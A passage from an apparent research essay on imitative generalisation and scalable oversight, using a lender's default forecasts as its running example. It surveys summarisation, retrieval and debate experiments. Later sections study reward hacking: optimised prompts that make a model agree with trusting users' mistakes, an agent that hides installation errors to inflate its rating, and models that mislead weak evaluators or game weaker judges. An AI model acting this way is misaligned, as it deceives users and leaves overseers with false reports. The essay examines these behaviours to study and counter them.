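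The estimated capacity per parameter depends on the setup. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter, falling to 0.7 when each parameter was stored with four bits of precision. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in one family of transformers trained on random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold 32,000 times as much information as the five pages.

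But the lender doesn't need everything the weights could store. A yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 20% carries at most 0.722 bits, so 100,000 past loans carry at most about 72,000 bits about how filings relate to default. At 4 bits per word, that would fit in about 18,000 words, or 36 pages. The 600,000 questions Polymarket has resolved carry at most one bit each, so the information in their outcomes would fit in a 150,000-word book.

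Both figures are upper limits, and most of those bits reflect chance. In the filing example, everything worth learning fits into one sentence about warnings and two default rates. But Christiano also considers past data with billions of examples, for which the limit is far more than anyone could read.

A pretrained predictor also contains knowledge from outside the lender's data. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a seven-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Annotators have outside knowledge too, but for their forecasts to match the predictor's accuracy, Z would have to supply whatever the predictor has learned that they don't know.

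Some of that knowledge may be hard to put into words, however long the text. Barnes points out that explaining in words how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples. The network that detected macular oedema in eye photographs apparently used signs that specialists had overlooked. A background text could convey those signs only if somebody could describe them.

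### Does the data have a compact core?

A commenter on *Learning the prior*, jon_crescent, argued that the proposal needs a "distilled core assumption", meaning that the key information in D fits into something much smaller, as the laws of physics summarise the movements of the planets. If no such core exists, Z will be too large to read, and people will need AI systems to help them use it. The labels for the target cases will then depend on how well those systems generalise, which is the problem Christiano set out to avoid.

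Christiano agreed with the assumption. He argued that a trained network's weights are already a condensed version of the data, and that Z only has to compete with them. He therefore expects Z to be about the same size as the weights. Such a Z might be compact compared with billions of examples, but it would be long for a reader. At 4 bits per word, matching the capacity of a network with one billion parameters would take 900 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

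In his original essay, he imagined an even larger Z, possibly trillions of words long, with another model producing any part of it on request. To make this workable, he suggested organising Z as a tree in which each object refers to slightly simpler ones, down to objects a person can read directly. The search would adjust a short numerical code from which the model generates the tree. He later moved away from this idea and now wants Z to reflect the structure of the trained network. He wants to solve the problem first for a person who has time to study all of Z, and expects that extending the solution to people with less time will be straightforward.

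Christiano's main reservation is that this seems very hard and may only restate the original problem. A Z that predicts about as well as the network may have to look much like the network's weights, and a list of a billion numbers wouldn't help an analyst forecast a default.

The commenter's objection about AI assistance is also partly answered by Christiano's point that the developer can train the assisting systems on past and target cases together, instead of training them on one and using them on the other. But Lukas Finnveden asked Barnes why people who have such help shouldn't consult the past data directly. Barnes answered that without Z, they would have to search the whole dataset again whenever a question depended on it, distrust the model's answer, or hope it was right. The lender would have to search 100,000 filings for each new forecast. Condensing them once spreads the work over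 all the forecasts.

### A network with labelled parts

Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might describe neuron 327 as indicating dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. A person runs the network on a photograph, assumes the notes are correct, and bases her forecast on which parts are active. The search starts from a network already trained on the labelled photographs and adjusts the weights and the notes together.

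False notes are the main danger. A note that described the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs as well as a true note. The prior is supposed to prevent this, because people judge whether the notes make sense given the connections in the network. If they saw that the snow detector alone could activate the husky detector, without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat, they would rate the notes as implausible.

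This form of Z can leave some steps unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs. A written text would have to explain how to find edges by comparing neighboring pixels, and then how to combine the edges into ears and tails. With the annotated network, the person only needs to know which detectors are active.

The lender would benefit in a similar way, because the network can process all 900 pages. A note might describe one part of the network as responding to loan conditions that a company is about to break. The analyst would see that part become active for page 612 even if she hadn't opened the page, so her forecast would no longer depend only on the pages she had read. She would be relying on the note being correct for filings she can't check in full.

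Barnes compares this with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and have people use that knowledge without running the network to make decisions. Microscope AI extracts human-readable knowledge after training, while imitative generalisation would search for it directly. Both require that everything the network knows can be expressed in a form people can understand. The team that built OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every significant neuron in several image networks, learned a lot from it about recognising dog breeds. Barnes is unsure whether such tools could give a person everything a network knows.

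### Judging a text that nobody can read in full

Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason science is necessary. Barnes answered that science is mostly collecting data and measuring how well theories fit, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit equally well. She also argued that no available prior is better than people's best judgement with AI assistance. If people trusted a network's inductive bias more than their own judgement, they could adopt that bias as their prior.

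Because the search looks for texts with high scores, it will also find texts that the plausibility model overrates. This is one reason people must keep judging the texts that the search finds.

The prior of a long text is hard even to define. If Z is a list of statements, its prior is the probability that all of them are true. A thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 99%, have only a 0.004% chance of all being true, and a single impossible statement reduces the probability to zero. Statements are also rarely independent. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses what this implies for the proposal.

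Irving, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, considers several ways of writing that a husky is a large, fluffy dog similar to a wolf. If one of these sentences has a 90% probability of being true, the probability that four of them are all true is also about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, which also has a 90% probability, lowers the joint probability to about 80%. Treating all five statements as independent would give 59%. With 100 wordings of the husky sentence alone, the same mistake would give 0.003% instead of about 90%.

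Sorting the statements into separate groups wouldn't solve this, because there is no clear boundary between the groups. Language models can represent sentences as points in a continuous space, where a sentence about huskies can change gradually into one about tomatoes, with each intermediate sentence closely related to its neighbours.

People cope with complicated material by considering a few statements at a time. Irving asks whether they could judge all of Z this way, by working out its probability from the probabilities of small sets of n statements. *notes on learning the prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. Any two of the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" occur together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", any two events still occur together with probability 1/4, but all three never do. Someone who checked only pairs therefore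 couldn't tell a text that may be true from one that contradicts itself.

In the discussion, Rohin Shah suggested splitting Z in half. If Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the first half might have a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second half, given the first, 10⁻¹⁷. Splitting repeatedly eventually leaves a single sentence. But the probability of that sentence depends on all the other sentences in Z, and Irving doubts that people could judge it directly.

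The probabilities in Z can have the wrong total even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose Z contains 100 explanations for a rise in defaults, only one of which can be true, and gives each a probability of 5%. Someone who checks ten of them sees a total of 50% and notices no problem, but all 100 add up to 500%. Irving thinks a working version of Christiano's scheme would have to estimate such totals, and that doing so could catch errors that checks on individual arguments would miss. He describes his ideas for how to do this as vague.

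A related check would compare assumptions across questions. Irving uses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it responds weakly. An adviser asked about each policy on a different day could recommend both. If all forecasts share one Z, it should contain only one view about supply, but if it contains two, someone still has to find the contradiction.

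Irving also expects that Z will probably be the network's own weights. Shah warned that as AI systems become more capable, they may find misleading arguments that exploit any approximation people use to judge such a Z. Irving answered that a large enough safety margin can make an approximation reliable against any opponent, as with some methods for rounding numbers in computers. Nobody has shown how large the margin would have to be for a background text.

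### Experiments with optimised prompts

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure with people. Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and later said in an interview that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. The closest practice is prompt optimisation, which searches for better written instructions for a language model without changing its weights. The instructions correspond to Z, and the language model to the person who reads them.

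Madras and colleagues tested the effect of adding a plausibility score to a search for an instruction that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in online comments. When they scored instructions only on accuracy, the search produced the 30-word instruction, which had an error rate of 8.7% on the training comments and 14.1% on new ones. When they also favoured instructions to which a language model assigned a high probability given a description of the task, the search produced "Is this hate speech?". Its error rate was 13.1% on the training comments but only 11.2% on new ones, compared with 14.5% for a handwritten instruction.

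The task description mattered, because the same method without it gave an error of 14.9% on new comments. These results come from one dataset with at most 160 training comments per instruction, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

The method rests on a mathematical bound, which also shows an advantage of a short Z. For losses between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, a standard version limits how much worse a text can do on new cases than on m past ones:

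gap ≤ √[(−log Prior(Z) + log(m/δ)) / 2m]

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 100,000 past loans and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.08 for a one-page text of 2,000 bits and 0.19 for five pages of 10,000 bits. For a network whose weights take up 3.6 billion bits, the formula gives more than 100, which guarantees nothing. The bound applies to new cases of the same kind as the past ones, so it doesn't cover a change from cheap to expensive credit. It also requires prior probabilities that add up to at most 1 over all possible texts, and human plausibility scores may not meet that condition.

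Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, studied whether people can read what such a search has learned. They focused on reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its developers calculate it. They used GEPA, in which one language model repeatedly revises another's instructions to increase the second model's reward, and compared it with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

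The experiments used three settings with deliberate flaws. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model got a reward for following it. In the second, the model got a reward for agreeing with users' mistaken ideas if those users had trusted AI advice in the past, but not if they were sceptical. In the third, the model built chains of words and then criticised its own work. Another model graded the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a weakness could lower the reward.

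In all three settings, most of the optimised instructions that led to frequent reward hacking described it openly. In the setting with trusting users, one set of instructions told the model to check its memory of past conversations, contradict people who consult doctors or lawyers, and confirm the suspicions of those who rely on blind trust. Models trained by reinforcement learning described their hacking less consistently in their written reasoning. In the trusting-user setting, they very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

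Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacking from the instructions. This generally reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task, but sometimes the remaining phrases still indirectly encouraged some hacking.

In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This could mean that some of what the weights had learned didn't fit into a readable text, which would support Christiano's expectation of a large Z. But the search may have missed better texts, because it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. Giving the search examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap in reward.

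These experiments leave out the human prior. Biddulph and Carroll's search maximised reward alone, and the check for unwanted instructions came afterwards. Christiano's scheme penalises implausible texts during the search, so the search can look for a plausible text that fits equally well. The instructions were readable mainly because the model that wrote them normally writes plain English. Other search methods can find random-looking strings that steer a language model just as effectively. A person couldn't use such a string to forecast anything, so it would score badly under Christiano's scheme even without the penalty for implausibility.

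Because a language model reads Z, the text can also leave out things the model already does or assumes. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often skipped the self-criticism without being told to, so Z did not need to include that instruction. A lender could use the same method to find instructions that help a language model forecast its past loans, and have a credit analyst review them. If the model already treated companies with growing sales as safe, the instructions might not mention this assumption, and the analyst would have no chance to correct it.

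## Helping annotators reach more of the input

A background text can explain what a broken loan condition means, but the annotator still has to find the condition in a 900-page filing. Software can search the filing for her, summarise it, or have two language models argue about it. She then sees only what the software passes on, so anything it leaves out can affect her forecast.

### Summaries of summaries

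In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels using labels from people who hadn't read them. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised every passage, and the program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again. It usually took two more rounds to reach a single summary of the book.

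At every level, people read a short text, either part of the book or a string of summaries, and then wrote a summary of it or chose the better of two. Reading a passage from the book took about 2.5 minutes, and each comparison took another 1.5. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks.

The labellers compared each summary only with the text in front of them, so people working at higher levels treated errors from lower levels as facts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level would see that summary but not the passage.

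To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. The readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors.

Suppose a warning in a company's filing has a 90% chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising. An annotator who reads only the final summary will then find the warning 66% of the time, compared with 25% if she reads five random chapters instead. If she finds no warning, the correct forecast is 10.6% after reading the summary and 16.8% after reading the chapters.

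This calculation assumes that the summariser loses warnings at random. In practice it may drop the same kinds of information every time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a growing resentment between characters, built up from details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. A company's slow loss of customers could disappear in the same way. Every annotator who relied on the summaries would miss it, even if they had never agreed on which chapters to read.

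By tracing a fact in a summary back to the original passage, an annotator can catch a warning that the model invented, but not one that it left out. Letting annotators consult the original text at every level of summarization might have reduced the accumulation of errors. Wu and colleagues found this idea appealing, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and consulting the original would have complicated the annotators' task.

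Longer summaries can also help. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about books and film scripts from the summaries alone. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, was 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the longer summaries one level below. An earlier system that searched the original text for each question scored 32.0, although it used a different, much smaller model.

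### Searching for relevant passages

A retrieval system divides a text into passages and ranks them by how closely they match a question. It can compare their words, or it can compare lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The annotator reads only the highest-ranked passages. Because the system selects these passages for the specific question, they can include details too small for a chapter summary.

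A program can check that a quotation appears word for word in the filing. Checking a summary takes longer, because someone has to read the passage it came from. Neither check shows whether the rest of the filing contains something more important. A single quotation can prove that the filing contains a warning, but confirming that it contains none requires reading the whole filing.

Suppose a retrieval system picks five chapters for the annotator and includes the warning 80% of the time when there is one. If she finds no warning, the probability that the filing contains one is

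(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75) = 0.0625

and her forecast should be 8%, less than half the correct forecast for exactly the same text in five randomly chosen chapters.

### Why it matters who chose the evidence

The correct forecast depends on both what the chapters contain and how they were chosen. In each row of this table, the annotator has read five chapters and found no warning.

| Who chose the chapters | Probability of a warning elsewhere | Correct forecast |
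|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 20% | 16.8% |
| A search system that finds 80% of warnings | 6.25% | 8.0% |
| The company, which never shows a warning | 25% | 20.0% |
| A critic who has read everything and always shows a warning if there is one | 0% | 4.0% |

An annotator who treats all four selections as random forecasts 16.8% each time. She learns nothing from the company's selection, because every filing has at least 19 chapters without a warning, so her forecast there is too optimistic. For the critic's selection her forecast is much too pessimistic, because the absence of a warning there proves that the filing has none.

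She can also learn from a missing chapter. Suppose warnings appear only in chapter 12, and companies choose whether to show it to her. Companies with a warning never do, while half of those without one do. If a company withholds the chapter, the probability of a warning is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40

and the correct forecast is 29.6%, well above the base rate of 20%. If every company without a warning showed the chapter, withholding it would prove that there was a warning, and the forecast should be 68%. Many annotators would probably not make this correction, just as many of Enke's participants ignored the hidden numbers.

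Selection also affects what a model can learn from the forecasts. The true rates are 68% for filings with a warning and 4% for the others. The average labels are 29.6% and 16.8% with random views, and 56% and 8% with the search system. The search system's labels are much closer to the true rates, but this assumes that it misses warnings at random. If it always missed the fifth of warnings that companies write in technical language, filings with those warnings would always get the label 8%, the same as filings without a warning, and the annotators would share a blind spot. Annotators who read random chapters would still find a quarter of the technical warnings.

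The lender could combine the two methods by showing each annotator the four highest-ranked chapters and one chosen at random from the other 16. If the top four contain as many warnings as the top five did, filings with technical warnings get an average label of 11.5%, compared with 7.8% for filings without a warning. A model can learn this small difference from enough labels.

### Debate over a passage the judge cannot read

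The critic in the table is useful because he has a reason to look for warnings. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, gives both sides such a reason. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. If one quotes only the reassuring chapters of a filing, the other can quote the warning.

Two early experiments with passages from QuALITY found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges with limited time saw arguments for different answers along with snippets of the text, and could click a snippet to jump to its place in the passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments and had no strong incentive to abstain.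 Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit, because the arguments averaged above 7 out of 10 for quality in a sample the researchers checked.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debates run longer and recruited experienced debaters from New York University. The questions were about science-fiction stories, which the judges couldn't read at all. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. One round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

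After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Raising the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 80% adds 0.19 to the score, which is worth nearly four extra rounds. This setup is closer to the lender's task than a forced choice is, because the judge reports a forecast and must decide how much more evidence to read.

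The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter and used 39% less quoted evidence. Before hearing any arguments, judges almost always put the probability near 50%, so they learned a good deal about the story from both methods. But everyone who had read the full passages without a time limit answered these questions correctly, so judges were missing something even after a debate.

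In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the errors in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled experts to make debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. They found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. They also added consultancies and AI debaters partway through the study, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

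In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge for the answer on these tasks.

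*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of debate's gains with hidden passages come from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Finding evidence would already help a lender whose annotators can't read whole filings. But a good search system might provide much of that benefit without a debate, and comparing debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't test whether it would.

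### Recent debate experiments

Elasky and colleagues tested what debate adds when the judge can see the whole input. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. These conditions are still a hypothesis because the study covered only five combinations.

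This suggests that the lender should have a second model look for omissions in a summary and give the annotator its objections, with page numbers so she can check them. A full debate may not be worth the extra reading.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges chose between two statements, so even 57.6% was not far above chance.

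When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A weighted vote of several judges gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win by how they present the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, fallacies or unnecessary length, or to exploit people's tendency to give too much weight to the first thing they hear. These changes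 moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single technique had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so manipulation in ordinary debates may be less effective, although a debater trained to win would keep using the techniques that worked.

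The debaters could also work together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants resolve their disagreements step by step and present the result to the judge. This outperformed debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the conflict. If both consultants missed the same warning, though, the judge would see that they agreed but not that they had left something out.

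### Arguments too long to check

If one debater claims that a filing contains no warning, the other can refute the claim by quoting one. But an argument that a company will survive could depend on hundreds of smaller claims about its customers, costs and loans. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. The opponent may know that something is wrong but can't show the judge where the flaw is, so a dishonest debater can force a draw.

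Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. An opponent who has to guess which one has a 0.1% chance of being right. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and otherwise the argument looks sound. The judge is like an annotator who reads a few random chapters, except that the author of the argument can deliberately make the flaw hard to find.

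*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which one debater, the prover, divides an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to identify the false one. The rewards are designed so that the prover can't gain from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. This result is theoretical, and the lender would still have to check whether the probabilities are reasonable.

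### When a model is rewarded for how its work looks

A model can influence an annotator's judgement if it writes the summary she reads and is rewarded when she approves of it, but it can't change a forecast she has already given. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the system to get high rewards from that model.

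Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the people see only part of this behaviour. Let G be the true value of something the system does, and G_obs the value an evaluator expects after seeing her part of it. The two possible errors are

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Let J and J_obs be the averages of G and G_obs over everything the system does. Ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs, but the developer wants to maximise J. A system shows deceptive inflation if the average overestimation and J_obs are both higher than they would be under the behaviour with the highest J. It shows overjustification if the average underestimation and J are both lower than under that behaviour, because it then gives up real value to make a better impression.

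Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, and the optimal behaviour wouldn't have looked best to the evaluators, the selected behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observations. The proof follows from the fact that

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The selected behaviour has a higher J_obs than the optimal one but a lower J, so it must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one does.

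Their main example is an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points. The evaluator sees only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as stopping after installing the driver.

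The table gives the average true value of each choice and the value the evaluator expects based on the log. In the first case, the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time, and she thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does next | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
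|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install the program openly, but with these rewards, hiding errors looks better whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%. Hiding errors to look better is called deceptive inflation. In the second case, the agent should stop, but the evaluator would then suspect a hidden failure. To show that it has nothing to hide, the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation with a synthetic evaluator, and the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

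In the lender's case, a model rewarded for reassuring summaries could leave out warnings that annotators wouldn't otherwise find. If annotators became very suspicious, the model might instead fill its summaries with evidence that it had checked minor details, leaving less space for important information.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can take those beliefs into account when interpreting her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices in that case were compatible with several sets of values.

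The corrected method failed in the first case from the table, where the agent again hid errors. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average of how much she values the two kinds of success, so the learner can wrongly give a high value to success with suppressed errors, even after more comparisons of the same kind.

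Listing every sequence of events an evaluator might believe in is impractical, so Lang and Forré model her beliefs about a smaller number of features, as in the earlier calculation with b, the annotator's probability of a warning. Their example is a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp. A developer who knew this could credit their approval to grasping instead of to what the hand did.

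But if evaluators always believe that a successful grasp and a smooth movement occur together, their ratings show only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. They also show that the developer doesn't need to know the evaluators' exact beliefs. A broader model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true belief model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large language model, provided that a linear formula can convert those features into the ones people use.

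### Evaluators with too little time or skill

The problem also occurs with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied people with limited time or expertise who evaluated computer programs and answers to questions. According to Lang and Forré, the models led these evaluators to overestimate how well the models had performed. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

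Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar effect with a language model as the judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The judge could read each solution in full, so the cause was its limited ability rather than a restricted view.

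Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 45%.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain complicated errors. A lender would face the same difficulty if a critic needed several pages to explain why a loan condition mattered.

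The lender could also have people read a random sample of filings in full and penalise the model for warnings missing from its summaries. If people check 2% of the summaries, omitting a warning still increases the model's reward on average unless the penalty is at least 49 times the reward for an unnoticed omission. If they check 10%, a penalty of nine times that reward is enough. Either way, the checkers have to recognise the warning when they read it.
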